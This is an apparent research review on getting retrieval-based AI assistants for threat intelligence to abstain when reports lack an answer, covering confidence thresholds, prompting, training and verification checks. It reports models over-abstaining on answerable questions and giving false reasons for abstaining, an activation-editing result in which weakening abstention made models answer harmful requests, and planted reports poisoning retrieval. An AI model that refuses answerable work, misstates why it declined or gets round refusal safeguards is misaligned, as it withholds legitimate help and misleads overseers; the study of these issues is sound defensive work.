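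The third source is agreement. The system answers the same question several times, and its confidence is the share of answers that match. This catches answers that the model makes up differently each time, but not wrong answers that come from the same faulty search. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the model answered "Ramesses II" five times out of five because the search had led to him. A model can also repeat a wrong answer when the search finds nothing and it answers from memory.

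Julka measured how common this is on six sets of general and medical questions. All five attempts agreed on 42% of the wrong answers when the system searched a knowledge graph, and on 59% when it searched text. The search did not cause all of these errors, since a model can also consistently misread good passages. Julka then tried accepting an answer only if the attempts agreed and both the retrieved passages and the graph supported it. This rule accepted only 7.7% of answers. Of those, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. Even 91.9% would miss the 96.7% threshold.

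Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested how well agreement predicts whether an answer is right when the passages do and don't contain it. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On English questions, the agreement of a small Llama model scored 0.026 when one of ten passages contained the answer, 0.192 when none did, and 0.127 when it was given no passages. Agreement was therefore a poor guide when the passages lacked the answer, which is when the team needs it most. The scores exclude questions the model declined, including many it could have answered without the useless passages.

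Rewording the search between attempts, as Soudani and colleagues do, should help. Their method retrieved an average of 25 different documents per question, compared with 16 for other methods. But if the collection holds only one report on Slate Heron, every rewording will find that same report.

Qian directly tested whether confidence follows the facts by inserting one false sentence into each of 45 reports. When Qian added a claim that the attackers had used a made-up vulnerability, two cheap models accepted it in 96% and 100% of cases, with high confidence. That is hardly a fault, since the claim was then in the report. A more telling test used a sentence that mentioned a made-up vulnerability but described it as unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked the vulnerability to the attack in 27% of the reports, with an average stated confidence of 98, while GLM-5.3-Flash did so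 in 4.5%.

Confidence can still help an analyst decide what to check first. Among the CVE numbers that Qian's models repeated most consistently, 17% to 19% matched the answer key, compared with 5% to 6% of all the numbers they listed. An analyst who started with the most consistent numbers would find about three times as many correct ones per hour, but the match rate is still far too low to justify patching without checking. For attackers' names, ranking by confidence failed at the top of the list, where 11 of the first 13 names were wrong.

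### Telling the model the threshold

A team could state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right answer. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models kept answering nearly every question, even on an exam where most of their answers were wrong.

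The researchers then applied the rule outside the model, using the model's stated confidence. With high penalties on the hardest exam, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, and the other nine models' scores also improved. All ten still scored below zero, the score a system would get by never answering. The rule fails when a model states 90% confidence in answers that are mostly wrong.

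In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found the same insensitivity to the stated threshold in 12 versions of four small open models. When the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. In another test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers, but the threshold still made almost no difference.

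*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that models do use their confidence to decide whether to abstain. The findings are compatible if a model has its own cut-off and the one in the prompt has little effect. In either case, ordinary software should compare the model's confidence with the cut-off.

### Setting the threshold on past questions

A team can choose a threshold without trusting the confidence score as a probability. It needs a set of past questions that it didn't use to build the system, including the ones that the reports don't answer, in roughly the proportion that analysts ask them. Somebody checks each of the system's answers against the reports. Suppose 200 such questions give these results:

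| Confidence score | Answers | Right and supported | Wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 or more | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| 85 to 94 | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Below 85 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The team then adds up what each possible cut-off would have cost, in minutes:

| Rule | Abstain 20, wrong 600 | Abstain 20, wrong 40 | Abstain 300, wrong 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 16,800 | 1,120 | 16,800 |
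| Answer at 85 or more | 5,800 | 1,320 | 19,800 |
| Answer at 95 or more | 3,200 | 2,080 | 31,200 |
| Never answer | 4,000 | 4,000 | 60,000 |

With the first set of costs, the best cut-off is 95. With the other two, the system should answer everything, because even its least confident answers are right 60% of the time, above the 50% threshold. The method would also work with scores from 0 to 7 instead of 0 to 100, as long as higher scores go with better answers.

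Two hundred questions are few for setting a strict threshold. Two errors in 100 answers are consistent with a true error rate from about 0.6% to 7%, and the limit under the first set of costs is 3.3%. To be 95% sure of staying below that limit, the team would need about 90 answers above the cut-off with no errors. Moon reports results for a threshold of 75%. With 100 labelled questions, one small model did worse than it would have by never answering. With 200 it did slightly better, and 2,540 added only a little more.

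*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) shows that a confidence threshold set using one kind of question can fail on another. Qwen3-14B answered trivia questions from memory and then rated whether each answer was true. The researchers used 500 held-out trivia questions to convert these ratings into probabilities that the answers were correct, and released only answers above a threshold. With the threshold at 65%, at most 35% of the released answers should have been wrong. On new trivia questions, the system answered 40% and got 23% of those wrong, well within the limit. On questions that people had typed into Google, it answered 21% and got 63% of those wrong. The grading rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true error rates are lower.

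A stricter threshold can also make a system withhold almost all its answers. At 85%, the same filter released answers to only two of 2,000 trivia questions. Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to judge the answers. At the same threshold, it released 21% of the trivia answers, and 11% of those were wrong. On the Google questions, it released 4%, and a third of those were wrong.

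When Moon set the threshold on trivia and applied it to questions that included many obscure subjects, the models did worse at a 75% threshold than if they had never answered. Setting the threshold on those questions and applying it to trivia only made the models answer cautiously. A security team that tests its assistant on questions about famous groups such as APT28 risks the first kind of failure when analysts start asking about Slate Heron.

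New reports can have the same effect. When Qian moved from the old collection to 30 reports from 2022 to 2025, agreement still ranked the answers usefully, but the old cut-offs no longer fitted. Different kinds of answer may also need their own cut-offs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer the best choice when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a security team, the classes could be CVE numbers, server addresses and attackers' names.

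The right threshold can change with the share of unanswerable questions, even if the model and the reports stay the same. Suppose analysts ask 20 more questions about vulnerabilities that no report names, and the assistant answers all of them with a score above 95. In that band, 98 of 120 answers are now right, or 82%, and the wrong answers take up 13,200 minutes instead of 1,200. The scores don't show this change, so somebody has to keep checking a sample of the highest-scoring answers.

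## Can prompting or training teach a model to abstain?

Prompting and training are meant to make the model itself abstain, whereas a threshold filters answers the model has already written. Prompting or training can lower the false-answer rate just by making the model decline more often, so a team has to check whether the model has become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

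A prompt or training method should at least outperform declining at random. Suppose an assistant answers 50% of unanswerable questions and declines 5% of answerable ones. Replacing a random 40% of its answers with "not stated" would cut the false-answer rate to 30% but raise the over-abstention rate to 43%. A new prompt that reaches the same 30% with an over-abstention rate of 10% is far more selective. Even so, it may only have made the model more cautious, as a stricter threshold would. A model that has become better at telling answerable from unanswerable questions gives fewer false answers at the same over-abstention rate.

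### Instructions and examples in the prompt

The simplest instruction, "Answer only from the report," specifies the source but not what to do if the source lacks the answer. Li and Gu used a two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and abstain if not. Across three sizes of Qwen3, it raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions from about 50% to between 70% and 79%. Over-abstention stayed below 1%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by at most 2.1 percentage points. The test questions were mostly maths, history and science questions without documents to search.

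A strict report-only instruction can make models abstain too often. When Thakur and colleagues tried one on their Minecraft questions, the models declined many that had answers. Some of those abstentions were reasonable, because the search sometimes missed the passage with the answer.

An instruction to abstain also does little when the report itself is wrong, because a model that answers only from the report will repeat its mistakes. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models that abstained reliably when the evidence was missing. When he edited a passage to support a wrong answer, they still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the wrong name he had planted.

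The format of the passages may also affect abstention. *MemArena* (2026), a test of assistants that answer from a person's own records, reports that five models abstained less when they received the retrieved passages wrapped in JSON, a structured data format. Abstention recovered in all five when they received the same passages in plain text. The instructions changed along with the format, so either could be the cause.

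Worked examples show the model what an abstention looks like. The unanswerable example that Sinha and McDonald added to their radiology prompt lowered the false-answer rate but raised over-abstention by more. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) used five examples, one of them unanswerable, because that mix had worked best in a pilot. The effect depended on the model's size. With the examples, a 3-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, and its over-abstention rate rose from 18.8% to 23.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model abstained no more often, but the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained and correctly named the problem rose from 2.3% to 36.7%.

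### A "not stated" option

Offering "not stated" as a possible answer makes abstentions easy to count, but it can also lead a model to abstain on questions it could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three small commercial models 1,000 logic questions. Each question listed some facts and a conclusion, which the model had to call true or false. Every question had an answer, but when the researchers added "Unknown" as a third choice, the models picked it for about 35% of the questions and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

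The researchers then removed the option to abstain and asked the questions the models had declined again. The models got about 66% of them right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that these abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability to answer.

That conclusion seems too strong. If the models knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, a score of 66% means they knew only about a third. The option to abstain also made the models more selective. By the published averages, about 91% of the answers they gave were right, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything. A team that needs 96.7% confidence before patching would want the model to decline questions it gets right only 66% of the time, but a team whose analysts check every answer would lose many useful ones if it did.

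An unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had almost the same effect as "Unknown". Ling and colleagues suggest that models imitate the form of abstention instead of expressing uncertainty. But one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, so the model may have been uncertain and picked the only option that didn't commit it to an answer.

The models' explanations were less reliable than their choices. When asked whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the question or because it had no answer, they gave the second reason at least 94.6% of the time. An assistant could likewise tell an analyst that the answer isn't in the report when the assistant had failed to work it out.

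The "Unknown" option had little effect on questions with four choices, and among the Gemma models, larger instruction-tuned versions overused it less. The models chose it much more often when a question had no answer. For threat reports, the main risk is with yes-or-no questions that require inference, such as whether Slate Heron has attacked a healthcare organisation. A team that adds a "not stated" option should include such questions in its tests.

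### Random passages and near misses

Developers can also train a model on questions where the right reply is to abstain. The easiest way to get them is to pair ordinary questions with random passages. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed how badly this can fail. They trained T5-XL, an older language model, on answerable questions and on questions with random passages, for which the correct output was "unanswerable". They trained a second version that also saw the near misses from SQuAD 2.0. The table gives each version's abstention rate on passages that don't answer the question:

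| Test passage | Trained on random passages | Near misses added |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| About the question's subject, without the answer | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| Mentions the answer in an unrelated context | 68.1% | 100.0% |

ChatGPT wrote the passages for the last two rows. For a question about who played King Joffrey in a television series, one passage praised the actor's performance without naming him. The model trained on random passages had probably learned to check only whether the passage and the question were about the same subject. Nearly every passage that a search returns for a question about Slate Heron would pass that check.

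The paper gives no results for answerable questions, and a model that always abstained would score 100% in every row. The experiment therefore shows that random passages are poor training material, but it does not show that the second model could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The near misses in SQuAD 2.0 also follow a few recurring patterns, so a model trained on them may not notice when a passage lacks the answer in some other way.

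### Training on a single problem

Li and Gu used a single unanswerable question, the payphone problem with the missing rate, to train models to abstain. Their method, AbstentionOPSD, uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher that stays fixed. The student's prompt contains only the problem, while the teacher's also includes the two-sentence instruction about when to answer and when to abstain.

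At each training step, the student writes 32 responses. For every token in them, software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token. If s is the student's probability and t the teacher's, the gap between them is the sum of

s × ln(s/t)

over all possible tokens. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average gap.

Suppose the student has just written that the rate is missing, and it can only assume a rate or abstain. The student assigns these options probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the teacher assigns 40% and 60%. The gap is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. In routine arithmetic the copies agree and the gap is near zero, so training mostly changes what the student does when it detects that something is missing. After ten training steps, the student no longer needs the instruction to abstain, and nobody has to label the problem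 as unanswerable.

Li and Gu tested the result on 744 questions, 404 of them unanswerable:

| Model | Version | Abstained on unanswerable | Answerable questions right | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 53.5% | 84.7% | 0.3% |
| | With instruction | 69.6% | 82.6% | 0.6% |
| | Trained | 64.1% | 83.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| | With instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
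| | Trained | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| | With instruction | 78.7% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| | Trained | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |

For the two larger models, training worked better than the instruction on unanswerable questions but reduced performance on answerable ones slightly more. For the smallest model, the instruction worked better.

Training seems to work because these models already recognise missing information. Given a random unanswerable question and a random answerable one, a probe trained on the original 4-billion-parameter model's internal activations picked the unanswerable one about 96% of the time, and training the model barely changed that figure. Training instead made the model more likely to abstain once it had identified the problem. When its written reasoning correctly identified that a question was unanswerable, it still gave an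 answer 42.7% of the time before training and 4.5% afterwards.

The benefit of training depends on which problem is used. When the researchers restored the missing rate in the payphone problem, training on it no longer increased abstention. They also tried six other unanswerable problems from the top, middle and bottom of a ranking by the initial gap between student and teacher. The top four gave overall scores between 81.7% and 83.9%, compared with 86.6% for the payphone problem and 81.9% for the instruction without training. The bottom two gave almost no benefit. A team that trained on a problem of its own choosing might therefore do no better than if it had just added the two-sentence instruction to its prompt.

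Training the 4-billion-parameter model on 672 unanswerable problems worked about as well as training it on the payphone problem. The model trained on the larger set scored 86.0% overall, a difference of four or five questions out of 744, and its over-abstention rate was 1.2% instead of 3.2%.

The method is also limited for threat intelligence because it requires access to the model's parameters and token probabilities. Its test included no retrieved passages, and a model that detects a missing payphone rate may not detect that a CVE number in a passage belongs to another attack.

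### Rewarding the right explanation

Liang and colleagues rewarded a model for abstaining and for explaining what was missing. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 4,600 sample answers written by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable.

On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable problem, an answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if a judge model judged that the response had named what was missing.

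These rewards imply a threshold. Suppose the model would solve 90% of answerable problems and correctly explain 80% of unanswerable ones. If u is the probability that a problem is unanswerable, answering earns 0.9(1 − u) on average, and abstaining earns 0.86u − (1 − u). Abstaining is better when u is above 69%. Without the penalty for needless abstention, the threshold drops to 51%. The results show the same trade-off:

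| Version of the 3B model | Abstained on unanswerable | Over-abstention | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original, five examples in prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Trained without the penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Trained with the penalty | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Training with the penalty made the model better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Abstention rose by 58.7 points on unanswerable questions and by only 1.6 points on answerable ones. But the original model was a very low baseline, since it declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions. That is true relative to the original model, but compared with the version trained without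 unanswerable questions, accuracy was 10.3 points lower and abstention on answerable questions was 19.9 points higher.

A larger model with a good prompt was the better choice overall. With five examples in the prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model abstained on 66.2% of unanswerable questions and 15.0% of answerable ones, and it answered 70.8% of the answerable ones correctly.

Thakur and colleagues independently tested Abstain-R1 and two other abstention-trained models, this time with retrieved passages. All three abstained more than the models they were trained from, but they also attempted fewer answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones. If its added abstentions had been random, it would have attempted at most 17% of the answerable questions, so it did distinguish between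 the two kinds. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, abstained on 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training moved the models along the existing trade-off between abstaining on unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, without improving that trade-off.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* describes a less direct approach, in which a model learns to judge which of two solutions to a maths problem has the better reasoning. The researchers asked a stronger model to compare each pair eight times and kept the pairs on which at least five verdicts agreed. They trained models on about 70,000 comparisons before the usual maths training. After both stages, a 14-billion-parameter model abstained on 51.8% of the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, compared with 45.2%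 after maths training alone. About 92% to 93% of the abstentions were correct in both cases.

Training the same model directly on 23,000 unanswerable problems, mixed with 57,000 answerable ones, helped it catch more unanswerable questions but reduced its accuracy on answerable ones more. When the prompt invited the model to abstain, it got 68.1% of answerable questions right, compared with 84.0% for the model trained on comparisons.

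Comparisons helped less with retrieved documents. When sources conflicted and no answer had general support, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons abstained 35.1% of the time, compared with 31.6% after ordinary maths training and 42.1% before any of this training.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a training reward for models that search. Before training, the researchers estimate the probability p that the model will answer a question correctly. Abstaining earns a base reward of 1 − p, so answering earns more on average when p is above 50%. The reward for abstaining falls if the model starts to abstain too often. A team for which wrong answers do more harm would need a reward that sets a higher threshold.

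### Abstention and harmful requests

Changing how readily a model abstains can also change whether it refuses harmful requests. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* tested this by editing the activations of three open models as they generated text, without any training. The researchers compared activations for answerable and unanswerable questions and found a pattern associated with abstention. Strengthening this pattern made the models abstain, usually citing missing information rather than safety. Weakening it made them abstain less, but also made them answer most of the harmful requests they would normally refuse.

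Training may not have the same effect as these edits. After training with AbstentionOPSD, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 98.4% of harmful requests, up from 93.8%, and still refused no harmless ones. The increase could be chance, since the percentages match 63 and 60 out of 64 requests. Li and Gu were also training the model to abstain more, whereas the harm in the editing experiment came from making models abstain less. The risk may therefore be greater for a team that finds its assistant too cautious and trains it to answer more often.

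After any such training, a team should test the model on harmful requests again. The team should also test it on ordinary questions about malware, because an assistant that refuses to explain what Tindrop does is of little use to security staff.

### Near misses from a team's own reports

A security team can build training questions from the dates of its reports, as Thakur and colleagues did with wiki pages. The team picks a cut-off date, lets the assistant search only earlier reports, and writes questions about facts that appear only in later ones. Suppose a report from June 2026 states that Slate Heron entered Harrow Freight through a flaw in file-transfer software. If the assistant's collection ends in April, "Which vulnerability did Slate Heron exploit at Harrow Freight?" is a near miss.

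In Thakur and colleagues' version, one language model writes a short scenario from the older pages and adds a question about a newer fact. A second model searches the older pages to make sure they don't contain the answer. The researchers reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand and discarded 21 malformed ones. They also limited the number of questions per page and discarded any with words such as "recently", which could reveal that a question was unanswerable.

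The scenario makes the questions harder. All ten models tested abstained more often when the researchers removed it. Analysts give similar background when they mention the group, the victim and the malware before asking about the vulnerability, so the training questions should include such background too.

Deleting the sentence that answers a question produces another useful kind of near miss. The team asks "When did staff remove Tindrop at Harrow Freight?" once with the full report and once without the sentence that gives the dates. The correct reply changes from "17 March" to "not stated". A model trained on such pairs can't succeed by learning to decline every question about dates. The team has to check that the rest of the report doesn't reveal the answer, for instance by mentioning that Tindrop ran for two weeks from 3 March.

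The training set also needs plenty of answerable questions, including some that require inference, or the model may learn to decline any question whose answer the report doesn't state outright. The sample reply to each unanswerable question should name the missing fact. The team should keep some attackers and campaigns out of training and use them for testing. Splitting the reports at random isn't enough, because two companies may describe the same attack.

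Nobody seems to have published a test of abstention training on threat reports. *TIAR* (2026), another training method, leaves even retrieval from documents to future work. Minerva trains models for threat intelligence, but its grading prompt treats a refusal as a bad response. Until somebody runs such a test, a team has more reason to start with the two-sentence instruction, which it can try on its own questions in a day and remove if over-abstention rises.

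## Which checks around the model catch unsupported answers?

A security team can also put checks around the model, and most of these work even with a commercial model that the team can't train. Suppose an analyst asks, "Which vulnerability did Slate Heron exploit at Harrow Freight?" The search returns two passages from the Slate Heron report and a third that gives the CVE number of the flaw another group exploited at a different shipping company. A model that fails to distinguish the two attacks will give that number as the answer.

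### Is there enough text to answer?

A sufficiency test checks, before the model answers, whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it, so the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. A reader may combine facts from the text but may not assume connections that the text doesn't make. The three passages are therefore insufficient, because nothing in them links the CVE number to Slate Heron.

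Language models can apply the definition fairly well. On 115 hand-labelled cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right label 93% of the time, which is consistent with a true accuracy of about 87% to 96%.

Joren and colleagues advise against blocking every answer when the text is insufficient, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly from memory but sometimes by guessing between two options. Losing those correct answers matters less for threat reports, where answers should come from the reports anyway. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. But they tuned this combination to predict whether an answer was correct, not whether the text supported it, so it could let through an answer from memory.

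A newer test, RINSE, needs much less computation. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026), which introduced the test, reports that 12 small and mid-sized models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of questions whose answers were missing from the documents, even when told to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. RINSE adds up three scores, which measure whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient when given them together.

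When given one set of passages that was sufficient to answer a question and one that was not, RINSE scored the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time. A leading commercial model reached 78.4% on the same task, and guessing would give 50%. RINSE takes 0.04 seconds on one graphics processor. On invented news stories, which no model could remember, RINSE reached 77.3%, while methods that judge a finished answer did little better than chance. The result on invented stories is encouraging for questions about a new group such as Slate Heron.

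However, a working system has only one set of passages to judge, so the team must choose a cut-off, and the ranking score doesn't measure how many good answers that cut-off would block. The three passages about shipping companies are also a hard case. Together they mention the group, the victim and a vulnerability, and one contains a CVE number, so two of RINSE's three scores could be high even though the link is missing.

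### A second search

If the text is insufficient, the system should search again before it declares the answer absent. The second search is more useful if it targets the missing fact. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes Certify, a method that repeatedly decides whether to answer, search again or decline, based on which of the question's requirements the evidence meets. For the Harrow Freight question, the system has evidence of the break-in but still needs to find out how the attackers got in.

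On three sets of general questions, Certify made better decisions than search agents and other sufficiency tests in their default configurations. The sets included unanswerable versions of questions, for which the collection lacked the deciding fact. Certify's guarantee holds only if the system has correctly identified the requirements and the links between facts, so it would not hold if the system wrongly linked the third passage to Slate Heron.

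A second search mainly prevents needless abstentions. For threat reports, it should cover the whole Slate Heron report and the group's other names, and then stop.

### A genuine quotation about the wrong attack

If the sufficiency test wrongly lets the question through, the team can still require the model to quote the text that supports its answer. But models often misquote when they copy freely. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) had three small open models put their quotations in square brackets. On one set of medical questions, only 37% of Mistral Nemo's quotations appeared word for word in the source.

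Their remedy restricts which tokens the model can pick when it quotes. Once the model writes an opening bracket, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact stretch of a retrieved passage, or a closing bracket, which lifts the restriction. With this constraint, 98% to 100% of quotations were genuine. The rare failures seem to have occurred when the model produced the opening bracket and the next letter as one token, which didn't trigger the constraint.

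A team can generally control a model's tokens this way only if it runs the model on its own. Otherwise, ordinary software can search the passages for the quoted words after the model answers, and reject the answer if the words are missing.

Genuine quotations did not make the models better at abstaining. One test had 1,420 questions about aviation and space, taken from SQuAD 2.0, of which 24.6% were unanswerable. The paper reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.92 for its method and describes the models' ability to abstain as strong. But this score rewards finding the answerable questions, so a system that answered everything would get 0.86. The published accuracy and recall imply these false-answer rates:

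| Model | One passage, free quotation | One passage, guaranteed quotation | Five passages, free quotation | Five passages, guaranteed quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Mistral Nemo | 59% | 70% | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44% | 46% | 50% | 49% |

The guarantee made almost no difference for two of the models and made Mistral Nemo worse. All three also gave more false answers when the researchers added four irrelevant passages of the kind a real search would return.

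Signé and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the quoted words but not the model's choice of what to quote. If the assistant quotes the CVE number and flaw description exactly from the third passage, the quotation passes the check even though it describes another group's attack.

A stricter rule might require the quotation to name Slate Heron or Harrow Freight. That would catch this error, but it would also reject "In both networks the group installed Tindrop", which names neither. The rule has to apply to the evidence, not the answer, or it would reject inferred answers such as "fourteen days".

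### Checking each claim against the text

Another check can compare each claim in the model's draft answer with the passages. *SURE-RAG* (2026) labels claims "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient", and allows the system to deliver only supported answers. In the draft about Harrow Freight, the claim that Slate Heron broke in is supported, but the claim that it used a particular flaw should get "insufficient". The system must withhold the answer if the claim that answers the question isn't supported, even if every other claim is.

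*SURE-RAG* also checks support across all the passages together, since one may name the group and another its tool. This avoids rejecting answers that depend on several passages, but an unreliable verifier could then link the Slate Heron report to the wrong CVE number.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CTI2TTP*, provide the best measurements of such a check on threat reports. Their system extracts attack techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue in four steps:

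1. A language model lists each separate action that the report describes.
2. Ordinary software finds the passage, at most five sentences long, whose words best match each action.
3. The model proposes up to five techniques for the action.
4. The model compares each proposal with the passage and the catalogue's definition, and gives it a score from 0 to 1. The system keeps proposals that score at least 0.7.

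In one case the model proposed "Proxy" for attackers who used false network addresses. The verifier rejected it because the passage didn't describe traffic passing through an intermediary, which the definition requires.

The researchers tested the system on 150 full reports with GPT-4o. On average, 82% of the techniques it listed were correct, and it found 95.5% of the correct ones. Without the fourth step, verification, those figures fell to 56% and 79%. The second drop is surprising because a verifier can only remove proposals. However, the version without verification applied a minimum confidence to the proposals instead, which may have removed some correct ones.

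Verification also rejected 24 techniques that the experts had marked as correct. In one case, the passage on its own didn't show a detail that the definition requires. A team can adjust the threshold to suit its needs. Above 0.75, more than 90% of the listed techniques were correct, but the system could miss up to a quarter of the correct ones. The best threshold differs between models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system did worse at 0.7 than a single prompt that asked the model to reason step by step, but slightly better at 0.85.

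The test contains no unanswerable questions, so it measures extraction rather than abstention. Rejecting an unsupported technique resembles catching a false answer, but comparing a passage with a fixed definition is easier than detecting that a CVE number belongs to another attack.

A verifier that looks only for similar text would be weaker still. *Evidence-Grounded Retrieval for Investigation Hunt Lead Generation from CTI Reports* (Prakash, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests what a team should look for in its own network. The system discards a suggestion unless its similarity in meaning to at least one retrieved passage exceeds a threshold. The researchers haven't measured how well this prevents unsupported claims. A second filter removes suggestions that don't fit the team's network, but the system keeps them all if none would pass, and a question-answering system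 with the same fallback could never abstain.

### Changing the names

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an answer comes from the passages or from the model's memory. It replaces the names in the question and the passages with invented ones, keeps everything else the same, and asks again. It does this three times, with different names each time. If the answer follows from the text, it should change along with the names.

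APT28 is a better example than Slate Heron, because a model remembers its sponsor. Suppose the analyst asks which state sponsors APT28, and the model answers "Russia". The software then renames the group, and also renames Russia if the report mentions it:

| Report | Answers with invented names | After restoring the real names | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Russia as the sponsor | Valdecor, Nova, Mirevan | Russia, Russia, Russia | Answer |
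| Names no sponsor | Not stated, not stated, not stated | Not stated, not stated, not stated | Abstain |

The system answers only if at least two of the three new answers match the original. Simply repeating the question can't expose a remembered answer that stays the same each time.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Twin Worlds on 2,000 unanswerable questions from the FaithEval set. GPT-5.1 abstained on 70.1% of them with the method and 5.1% without any check. A version of the Sufficient Context test did about as well, at 70.7%. But on two sets of mostly answerable questions, Twin Worlds abstained on less than 1%, while the sufficiency test abstained on 14% and 50%. Twin Worlds helped less when the task was to verify claims, a third of which lacked evidence, raising accuracy only from 62.6% to 65.5%.

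The paper also reports that on 200 hard unanswerable questions, Twin Worlds abstained on 71%, Sufficient Context on 11% and repeated questioning on 9%. This comparison is unfair to the other two methods because the researchers picked questions on which both favoured answering. Among the competing methods not used to select the questions, the best abstained on 31%. That is a fairer comparison, though it is still based on only 200 questions.

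Twin Worlds would probably miss the error about Harrow Freight. The model took the CVE number from the third passage, not from memory, and renaming Slate Heron doesn't change the number. A model that makes the wrong link once could make it in all three versions, and the system would then release the answer.

The software also replaces only people, organisations, places and dates, not malware names, file hashes or CVE numbers, so a famous malware name could still prompt the model to answer from memory. Even in ordinary text it missed a name in 4.3% of cases, and it may not recognise "APT28" as an organisation. A team would need to give it a list of known groups and malware.

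### When the report itself is wrong

An answer can pass all these checks and still be false, because the checks compare it only with the retrieved text. Joren and colleagues deliberately count a text as sufficient even if the answer it contains is incorrect. If a report gives the wrong CVE number, the model can quote it exactly, a verifier will mark it as supported, and Twin Worlds will mark it as consistent. The same goes for the single false passages that Setiawan tested, since nothing else in the text contradicts them.

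Outdated reports are the easiest case to handle because the system can look for a later version from the same company. But a newer report from another company isn't necessarily better.

A planted report is harder to catch, because its author can write it to match the questions that analysts ask. Ceraku tested a defence on 300 threat-intelligence documents, 90 of them planted. The defence scores each document's source and format when it arrives and rejects those with low scores. When an analyst asks a question, the defence shortlists relevant documents and ranks them by how well the rest of the collection supports them.

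The defence lowered the median number of planted documents among the five retrieved from about three to two, which is still enough to mislead a model. When the collection contained planted documents, the defended system lost more accuracy than the ordinary one, partly because it abstained more often. The experiment was a small proof of concept with 100 machine-written questions and simulated analyst feedback.

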